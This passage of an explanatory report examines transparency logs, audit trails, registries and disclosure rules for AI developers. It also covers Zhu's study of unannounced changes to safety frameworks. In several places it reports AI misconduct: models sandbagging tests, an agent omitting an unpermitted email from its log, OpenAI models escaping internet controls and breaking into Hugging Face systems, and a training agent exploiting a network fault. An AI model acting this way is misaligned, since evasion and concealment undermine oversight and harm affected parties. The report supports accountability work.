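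Streams then moved to another part of Google. The Royal Free London trust replaced its DeepMind agreements with Google Health ones in September 2019, and two years later Google decided to close the app (Olsen, *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*). DeepMind appears never to have announced a working version of the audit. Its reviewers had urged it in 2018 to find ways to make its public promises survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owner. But Streams worked without the log and hospitals used it anyway, so DeepMind lost little by delaying it.

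### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple made a public log a condition of using its own AI servers. Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. These requests can include private material such as a user's messages, so the phone checks the server before sending anything.

Apple uses an append-only log to record every version of the server software it deploys, and publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect. When a server starts, its hardware signs a statement identifying the server's software, which is called attestation. A user's phone checks the statement against the log and encrypts its request so that only servers running logged software can read it. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) considered this combination of enforcement and public inspection the most impressive part of Apple's design.

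If someone at Apple wanted to run a version of the software that secretly kept users' requests, they could either list it in the log, where a researcher might find the change, or leave it out, in which case phones would send it nothing. An intruder at a certificate authority faces much the same choice once browsers require logging.

The check would be worthless if staff could change a server's software after the server had passed. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* therefore rules out special access for its engineers, even during a serious outage, and any way to gain it by loading more software. According to 9to5Mac, Apple also designed the system so that an attacker who got into one of its data centres could not pick out a particular user's data.

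Apple makes the phone, the server and the log, whereas a browser maker mostly checks certificates from other companies. Outside researchers can inspect the server software, but users still depend on Apple's hardware to report accurately which software is running.

The log is also narrow in scope. It lets the phone check which software will handle a request and lets researchers examine how that software treats private data. It does not show whether the AI model gives dangerous answers or whether Apple tested it for them, so a harmful model running on properly logged software would pass every check.

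### Signed models and the files people run

Many developers publish their AI models as downloadable files, and users may want to know that nobody has altered a file since its release. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), for signing these files.

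Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing program hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes. The developer then signs the list, and if they do this through Sigstore, its log records the signing. The instructions for Sigstore's *model-signing* software advise developers to watch the log for signatures they did not make. Developers can also sign with their own keys, so a signed model may not appear in the log.

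NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also tested signing with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. Automatic signature checking is far less common. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that companies loading models onto their servers still had to set up the check manually. KServe, a widely used program for running models, accepted whatever files the storage site returned.

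Kliukovkin found that checking a model by hashing it during download adds less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, compared with up to 53 per cent for a separate pass afterwards. Kliukovkin's proposal to add the faster method to KServe was still under review in July 2026.

Full-size models are too large for most personal computers, so people usually run a quantized version, which stores the model's numbers with less precision. A third party often makes this version and can sign it, but even a verified signature does not show that the file came from the developer's model. The third party could have inserted a hidden flaw before signing.

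A user could detect this by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, as with the USB Armory's firmware. Volunteers routinely do this for Debian, a free operating system, and can exactly reproduce more than 96 per cent of the packages in one recent release. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face recorded the information needed to repeat their conversions. None recorded all of it. Nineteen gave the version of the conversion software, but none described the computer and settings used to build and run it.

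Small differences in these settings can make a genuine file look forged. Some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, rounding once, while others round after each step. The results differ slightly, and any difference changes the hash.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the collections. The published information was not enough to reproduce any of the files in the most common format. After they worked out the missing settings, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. They also found a setting that gave identical results on every machine they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Outsiders could therefore check many of these files if their makers recorded a few more details. A successful rebuild would not show whether the original model was flawed, because a correct conversion copies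 any flaws in that model.

### Records of how a model was trained

An outsider can repeat a conversion on an ordinary computer, but repeating the training of a large model would require the developer's private data and a large amount of specialised hardware. The training therefore has to be recorded as it happens. Two research systems, Atlas and AIBoMGen, do this in different ways.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system built at Intel Labs that hashes the data and files entering and leaving each stage of a model's development, from data preparation to deployment. Each stage runs in a protected part of the processor, which signs a record of what the software did. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so a reader can trace a finished model back to its data. The system puts these records in a public log based on Sigstore's.

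In early tests, Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time. The researchers tried it only on the further training of two fairly small models, and they noted that support for the specialised chips used in AI training was still a problem. Intel Labs warns that *atlas-cli*, its program for creating and checking the records, is unstable and not meant for real use.

In *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), developers submit their data, starting model and settings to a platform that does the training itself. The platform hashes the files, notes the software and settings, and signs the record. The system relies on the organisation that runs the training computers. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

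The platform's guarantee holds only if developers cannot run their own code, which could falsify the record. The platform therefore supports only a few standard kinds of training, and AI companies that write their own training software could not use it as it stands. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and leave a public log for future work. For now, a reader has to trust whoever holds the platform's single signing key.

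In its tests, AIBoMGen detected every unauthorised change to the finished files. But if someone submits a deliberately corrupted dataset in a valid format, the platform trains on it and signs an accurate record of the training.

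## Proposals for registries and audit trails of AI development, 2020–2026

Atlas and AIBoMGen record how developers trained a model, but not who judged it safe to release, or on what evidence. Since 2020, researchers and policy groups have proposed ways to record this. Some want developers to keep audit trails, some want governments to keep registries, and others want outside auditors to inspect the developers' files.

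Four features of CT are useful for comparing these proposals: log entries are public, they cannot be altered without detection, their readers are independent of the CAs, and browsers automatically reject unlogged certificates.

### Audit trails and registries, 2020–2024

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) set out ways for AI developers to make claims that outsiders could check. Ben Laurie, who co-designed CT, was one of its several dozen co-authors. The report said that AI systems lacked a traceable log of the steps in their design, development and operation, and cited the flight recorders on commercial aircraft as a precedent. It recommended that standards bodies write audit trail requirements for safety-critical AI and publish them free of charge.

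*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cites DeepMind's Verifiable Data Audit, the planned log of patient data, as a project that could give people confidence in such records. But it treats protection against tampering as a design consideration to weigh against others, such as efficiency. It also leaves publication to the developers and expects the trails to be useful mainly to auditors and regulators.

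In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) called for a law requiring developers to register with a government office any model about as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, or more so. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. It would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers would have a reason to ask for evidence of registration.

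This resembles Chrome's rule on unlogged certificates, because a developer that avoided the registry would lose its customers. But Chrome checks every certificate itself, while the registry would depend on customers asking about registration and on the authorities prosecuting violations. Registration would not require a model to pass any safety test.

Hadfield and colleagues proposed keeping the registry's entries secret. A draft of the EU's AI Act would have put model details in a public database, and they replied that protecting some commercial details encourages innovation. A developer that filed a false description would face penalties, including removal from the registry, but only officials could notice the false filing. *AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, developed the idea and proposed requiring developers to report safety information about a model before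 releasing it to the public.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes who should receive which information. Governments would receive the most, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would see evaluation results, incidents and safeguards, but not how a company had built its model. Developers would receive others' information only if they reported their own, and the reports they received could omit the reporting company's name to protect its reputation.

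The scheme has no technical protection against false or incomplete reports. If governments made reporting compulsory, Kolt and colleagues would rely on legal penalties and approved auditors. They also saw that a duty to disclose test results might discourage developers from testing rigorously. CT does not have this problem, because a CA cannot sell a certificate without creating something to log. But unless someone requires a test, an AI developer that fears the result can skip it and still release the model.

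The most public of the early proposals was the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), written by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about a California safety bill. It calls on companies to announce when a model first reaches a major new capability, as defined by the company's own safety plan. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe. They could redact the safety cases, and no regulator would have to approve them.

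The fourth measure is legal protection for whistleblowers. It matters because the other three depend on companies' honesty, and an employee may be the only person who knows that an announcement is missing. The proposal gives readers no way to prove that a company quietly changed a document after publishing it.

### The case for confidential audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt that publication can settle whether a company's safety claims are true. They want independent auditors to examine companies' private records and systems, then publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. If they are right, readers could learn little about the risk from a public log even if it is accurate.

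Much of the important evidence about AI safety is dangerous or unlawful to publish. A detailed account of how a company blocks requests for help with biological weapons would help people get around the block. Model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are valuable to thieves. Privacy and export laws restrict other material. Test questions also become less useful once developers can train models to answer them. If a public log entry omitted all this, readers could be left with a score and no way to judge it.

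An auditor with access can also investigate an odd result by repeating the test, switching off the safeguards, or interviewing an employee who objected to the release, while a log's reader can study only what the company recorded. The auditor's advantage may grow as companies keep some models for internal use, where outsiders cannot test them, and as models become better at deliberately underperforming in tests.

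Accurate records of one model can also give a false picture of the company. The public model may be well controlled while staff use a riskier one internally. A new tool or a relaxed filter can make a model more dangerous without changing the model itself, and components that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the tests covered. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computers and how its managers make decisions.

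The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers of an audit know how much it could have found. The cost figures are rough estimates, and the readiness dates, from January 2026, assume prompt investment.

| Level | What the auditors get | What they could still miss | Cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks with one system, and some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
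| 2, moderate | Months with deeper access, decision records and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Full access over several years, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring systems | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks of records, hardware and staff, on the assumption that the company may be lying | Entirely new methods of evasion; hardware compromised before delivery | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

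At level 2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's evaluation runs and look for cherry-picked results. Level 3 would add cryptographic records of training, and level 4 would add tamper-evident logging across the company's systems. The audit's conclusions would lapse if the company made a major change to what the auditors had examined.

Confidentiality measures can also keep an auditor's tests hidden from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that runs on protected hardware and lets an outsider evaluate a model without either side revealing its secrets. So far they have used it only on small systems that were not in production.

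The weakness of confidential audits is that the public has to trust the auditor. PricewaterhouseCoopers' attestation of DigiNotar was in force throughout the break-in, and Symantec accepted audits of its partners that had many gaps. Brundage and colleagues cite other warnings, including the accounting frauds at Enron and Wirecard. They would forbid auditors to depend on one client for much of their income, and would have an oversight body inspect the higher-level audits. They also say auditors should assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason.

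Most of those protections do not exist yet. The paper counts the research group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits, and at that level auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them. A public log could help these auditors detect altered results, even if its entries revealed very little. If a company had to log a hash of each result when it got it, a version altered later would not match the logged hash.

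### Identifying the tested model, or opening the laboratory

Two other proposals from 2026 would give the public much more. Under a scheme from August, a company would publish a hash of each model version it deploys, because it could otherwise change the model and keep the same name. It would then run the tests for its system card inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected processor that Atlas uses, and keep the complete transcripts. It would also place an exact copy of the model in escrow, for release on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once freely available models had become at least as dangerous.

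After the release, anyone could hash the model, confirm that it was the version customers had used, and rerun the tests. Rerunning the tests would work only if the model gave identical output each time. Before the release, the company could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, to show without revealing the weights that the hashed model had produced a particular answer.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already suggested using trusted execution environments to check that the model in use was the one tested. They warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. This weakness matters more for the treaties they had in mind than for a company's customers.

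A recording of one evaluation run does not show how many others there were, so a developer could run a test ten times and publish a genuine transcript of the best result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI tests, addresses this by asking whether the developer evaluated earlier versions without reporting the results. It also asks for a timeline from test to publication and mentions hashes of unpublished test plans as one form of evidence, but the developer still supplies the answers.

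The other proposal is part of a plan for a US–China agreement to slow AI development. Almost all research at the leading companies, including code and experiments, would become public at once. The weights and some training data would stay inside special data centres, where both governments would monitor them. Members of the public could buy computing time there to run their own experiments on unfinished models.

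To prevent theft of the weights, the data centres would limit outgoing information to about one megabyte a second, and a public database would keep a copy of everything that left. Other data centres would serve customers and run only models on an approved list, a rule similar to browsers' refusal of unlogged certificates. The plan estimates, very roughly, that about two-thirds of advances in AI methods would leak to secret projects. It still favours this arrangement because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than leaks. It concedes that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, the same problem that Kolt and colleagues had raised about compulsory reporting.

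### Logs of what AI agents do

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, for example by sending emails or running programs. Companies that use agents want reliable records in case something goes wrong, and several papers from 2026 describe tamper-evident logs for this purpose.

A simple version is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, as in Atlas's training records. An edit breaks the chain, but a person who controls the whole log can hide the edit by recomputing the later hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents a log of agents' requests to use tools, points out that only a hash stored elsewhere would expose such an edit, and it lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) use a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers, for the same purpose. *NovaFabric*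 (2026) describes signing and timestamping each run's record and keeping a separate Merkle tree for each customer.

None of this shows that the log is complete, which *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes from its goals. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that a log controlled by the agent's operator is not enough to establish completeness. If an agent sends two permitted emails and one unpermitted email but logs only the permitted ones, its log is identical to that of an agent that sent only those two, so no examination of the log can distinguish the two cases. An auditor needs a second record from something outside the operator's control, such as a mail server through which every email must pass. In an experiment they cite, a hash chain over an agent's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside the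 agent's software flagged all of them.

Even complete logs of this kind record what a system did but not why a company approved it. In a hypothetical example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent emails a document to someone outside the firm on 4 March 2026. One server's log shows that an employee, Alvarez, approved that document for that recipient at 10:02:11. The agent's log shows it sending the email three seconds later, and the mail server's log records delivery at 10:02:15. The attachment's hash matches in all three logs, so an auditor can conclude that the email had the approval the firm's policy required.

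The auditor still cannot tell whether Alvarez read the document or understood the risk of sending it. The logs contain even less about why the firm let an agent send documents to outsiders. Managers made that decision before the agent sent anything, perhaps in a meeting, and none of the agent's actions recorded their reasons. Similarly, a log of a cyberattack test might contain every command a model ran but not who judged the result acceptable or whether a colleague objected.

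*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording decisions in the same log as technical events. Software adds an entry when someone trains, tests or deploys a model. A manager adds one for each approval and each exception to the usual rules, giving the responsible person, the reasons and any conditions. An auditor can then check whether the approval came before the deployment and which test results already existed. The researchers built a small open-source version that links the entries in a hash chain.

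This is the proposal closest to a log of evaluation runs and approvals, but the log would stay inside the organisation. Outsiders might receive signed references and hashes but not the underlying records. Ojewale and colleagues also accept that the log records the order of events but not their causes. In their example of a bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage, investigators would still have to interview staff. A manager can also enter an acceptable reason for a decision that was actually made to meet a launch date.

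### How much the proposals take from CT

The table compares the proposals by the four features.

| Proposal | Are the entries public? | Could a reader detect changes? | Who would read them? | What would happen to an unlogged model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | Not necessarily | Depends on the design | Mainly auditors and regulators | Nothing specified |
| Hadfield and colleagues | No | Nothing specified | Government officials | Deploying or using it would be illegal |
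| Kolt and colleagues | No | Nothing specified | Governments, other developers and selected experts | Nothing specified |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Yes, with redactions | Nothing specified | Anyone | Nothing specified |
| Brundage and colleagues (2026) | Only a summary of the audit | Yes, at the highest level | Independent auditors | It would lack a valid audit |
| Ojewale and colleagues | No | Yes | Auditors with the organisation's permission | An optional rule could require approval before deployment |
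| Three-step scheme, August 2026 | The hash at once, the model later | Yes | Anyone, after the model's release | Nothing specified |
| US–Chinese transparency plan, 2026 | Yes, apart from weights and some data | Government monitors would check | Anyone | Data centres would run only approved models |
| Logs of agents' actions | Mostly not | Yes, with a hash held elsewhere | Mostly the operator and its auditors | Does not apply, since they log actions |

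Certificate Transparency (CT) appears mainly in the papers on agents' actions. *Right to History* (2026) openly models its system, PunkGo, on CT and presents it as doing for agents' actions what CT does for certificates. *NovaFabric* and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* cite CT as an example of an append-only log, and the second adds that a log under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) also cites CT, but says that its own log of automated policy decisions has no public service or witnesses. The policy proposals instead use precedents such as company registration, aviation safety and financial auditing.

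Engineers have therefore copied CT's hashes more often than its public entries or independent readers. Most of the proposals leave out automatic refusal, and without it developers could ignore a log as freely as CAs ignored the first certificate logs. Each proposal that includes it has a drawback. Hadfield and colleagues' proposal would need a new law, and the US–Chinese plan would need two rival governments to supervise the data centres. Ojewale and colleagues' rule would be easy to program, but the company that adopted it could waive it.

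## What AI developers must already put on record, 2025–2026

Ojewale and colleagues' approval rule would be voluntary, but California and the European Union already require large AI developers to publish or file certain safety documents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The duties cover safety frameworks, summaries of test results and reports of serious incidents. None of the duties described below requires a developer to publish its individual evaluation runs or the approvals that followed them.

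### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In its alert *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law's text, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

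A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it uses outside testers, and how it reviews test results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The public learns how the company says it makes such decisions, but the law does not require the company to publish any particular decision, who made it, or whether anyone objected.

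The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to list what changed or keep the old text online.

The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report, which can be part of the system card, summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Because a summary is enough, a developer can comply without giving the number of evaluation runs or identifying the exact version that staff tested.

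A developer needs no transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, because the law treats a model as deployed only once a third party can use it. The developer instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must limit access to staff who need the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

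The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that knowingly put a false test result in a voluntary public log might therefore already be breaking the law. If a developer redacts part of a published document, it must keep the full version for five years, but the publication rules set no retention period for a test that the developer never mentioned.

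### The EU Code and New York's RAISE Act

Companies sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they comply with the EU AI Act. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, a signatory must assess its framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. This is more than the justification California requires, but the duty is to inform a regulator, and a company can meet it with a changelog that makes a general remark about a whole group of promises.

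In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. The company's older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its safety policy and may define catastrophic risk differently, so a reader who wants to know what OpenAI has promised needs both documents.

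On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that finalized New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and brought it closer to California's SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), published in a legal journal's July–August issue, still gave the act's starting date as 1 January 2027. The act requires developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53.

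Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident under New York's RAISE Act, according to Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an article written by an AI model. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under the Act, so the exact content of the filings may depend on those rules.

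| Rule | What the developer must do | Deadline | Where the record goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Review its safety framework | At least once a year | Its website |
| SB 53 | Publish a materially changed framework with a justification | 30 days | Its website |
| SB 53 | Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | At release or earlier | Its website, often in the system card |
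| SB 53 | Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, closed to the public |
| SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services, closed to the public |
| SB 53 | Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
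| EU Code | Assess its safety framework | At least every 12 months | Kept by the developer, with any update going to the AI Office |
| EU Code | Send an updated framework and changelog | Five business days | AI Office |
| RAISE, from January 2027 | Report a safety incident | 72 hours | New York State |

The state laws face federal opposition. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Governor Hochul still signed the final version of New York's law three months later. California's SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

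### OpenAI's reviews between research and release

Developers also keep records because their own procedures call for them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a detailed account.

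A new OpenAI model first moves from an isolated research environment to everyday use by staff. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before the move, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily staff can monitor it. Some of the tests replay records of employees' past work with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model behaves.

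Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and publishes results in a system card. For the most capable models, it also brings in outside testers, and staff recheck the monitoring alerts from employees' use of the model. Each review should therefore produce a dated decision about an identified model and the evidence for it, which is close to what a log of approvals would record. OpenAI has not promised to publish these reviews.

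Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. If a system card reported only the final decision, readers could not tell from it whether leadership had overruled the group.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's board committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had often asked for more information before its final review. His testimony is quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring. The public learned of the two requests for delay from the lawsuit, but a log of approvals and refusals could have recorded them when the committee made them.

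OpenAI has since proposed a further decision point, before a model is finished. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that several senior managers should review each case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. The guidelines also ask for records of where a misaligned model's output went, for example into training data or the grading of other models, so that staff can undo the effects.

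These guidelines followed two security failures. In July 2026, during an internal cyberattack evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a report on 26 August, though SB 53 may not have required one. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the July break-in qualifies.

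The second failure, on 20 September, shows how precise a developer's records can be. An agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. These times are public because OpenAI chose to release them. Its disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

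By then OpenAI was rewriting the rules its reviewers apply. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that the company considered its original framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. Anyone judging an approval later will need the version of the framework in force at the time.

### Changes that developers did not point out

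In a September 2026 study, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how easily the public can follow such rewriting. The study covered every public version Zhu could find of twelve developers' safety frameworks, including fourteen files from the Internet Archive. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these developers, promise by promise, coding 710 promises in total.

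Zhu called a change material if it altered a promise's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength is not. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as its changelog or blog post, would learn of the change.

Some accounts mention a group of promises without saying what happened to them. Zhu therefore calculated two rates. The strict one counts these partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient one does not:

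- strict rate = (unmentioned + partly announced changes) / all material changes
- lenient rate = unmentioned changes / all material changes

Developers had published accounts of their revisions for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. They left 118 of these changes out of the accounts and only partly announced another 134. The lenient rate, which counts only the omitted changes, was 30 per cent, and the strict rate, which also counts the partly announced ones, was 64 per cent. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

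| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

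Some of the unmentioned changes are important. In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay releasing new ones, if its safety procedures fell behind. In the second version, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models, leaving only a clause that let it use third-party evaluators at its discretion. Its twelve-item changelog did not mention this. Google DeepMind had used a doubling in the speed of AI progress as an example in defining one threshold. It removed the figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

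Developers clearly announced other changes that weakened their safety policies. Meta, for example, stated in its changelog that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing promises, or 75 per cent, weakened or removed a promise or moved it to another document. If the 173 new promises are also counted as material changes, that share falls to a little under half. Zhu counted a promise as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75 per cent falls to 70.

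On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Developers seem to have left out weakenings entirely about as often as strengthenings, but described the weakenings more vaguely. The study draws no conclusion about whether anyone meant to hide the weakenings.

The study's main weakness is that no second person coded the data. A Claude model did much of the first pass, and Zhu, who had also written the coding rules, reviewed the difficult cases. The later checks also used Claude models, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. Two models that had not done the earlier coding agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material. Their agreement scores on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent were 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 researchers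 usually want for even tentative conclusions.

The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent during the checking, as Zhu reclassified silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The strict rate drops to 49 per cent if each section of a framework, rather than each promise, counts as one unit. There is good evidence that developers' summaries omit a large part of what changes, but the exact share depends on how a coder classifies and counts the changes.

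California's requirement that developers justify changes has not visibly helped. The strict rate was 60 per cent in the three pairs completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent in the five completed afterwards, but these are too few pairs to show the law's effect. The most informative accounts were redlines, which are copies with every edit marked. Only Anthropic published them, for five of its revisions but not for its largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu traced one of these redlined revisions in full. The redline showed all five material changes, while two of them counted as silent in Anthropic's written summaries on the strict measure.

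### What a log of framework versions would fix

The study also found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text under the same web address or version label. Most of these edits were harmless, such as a corrected surname or a missing line in a table of contents. The two material edits were both in Meta's framework. By late March 2025, it defined the models it covered more narrowly and had a different trigger for withholding a model. Because it was still labelled version 1.1, two people could have quoted that version accurately and disagreed about what Meta had promised.

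An append-only log would expose this kind of replacement, in which a new file keeps the old version label. Suppose Meta had to log the hash and version label of each framework file it put on its website. Logging the second file would leave two hashes under one label, which a program could detect as easily as in the Go checksum database. If Meta did not log the second file, the file on the website would not match any entry in the log. Somebody would still have to download the file and compare it, as the watchdog group The Midas Project already does with AI companies' policies.

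Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that covers the company's legal duties, has a changelog describing four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The first three are no longer on the site that hosted them, so readers cannot check the changelog against the texts. A log of hashes would let anyone who had saved an old copy prove it was genuine, but nobody could recover a lost text from its hash. To preserve withdrawn versions, a log would have to hold the documents themselves. That should be easy for frameworks, which are short and already public. Outsiders could keep copies of the whole log in case its operator stopped serving old entries.

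If every version were available, anyone could produce a redline without the developer's help. This would make unannounced changes easier to find, but it would not explain them. A redline marks a changed threshold and a corrected comma the same way. The one that Zhu traced contained 15 blocks of edits, six of them only editorial. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic published nothing to indicate whether the promise had become stronger or weaker. If a company has reorganised its whole framework, a redline may mark almost every line.

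Zhu therefore proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A log could store that list beside the new version and prove that the developer had not rewritten it later. People would still have to read the old and new versions to check whether the list was complete.

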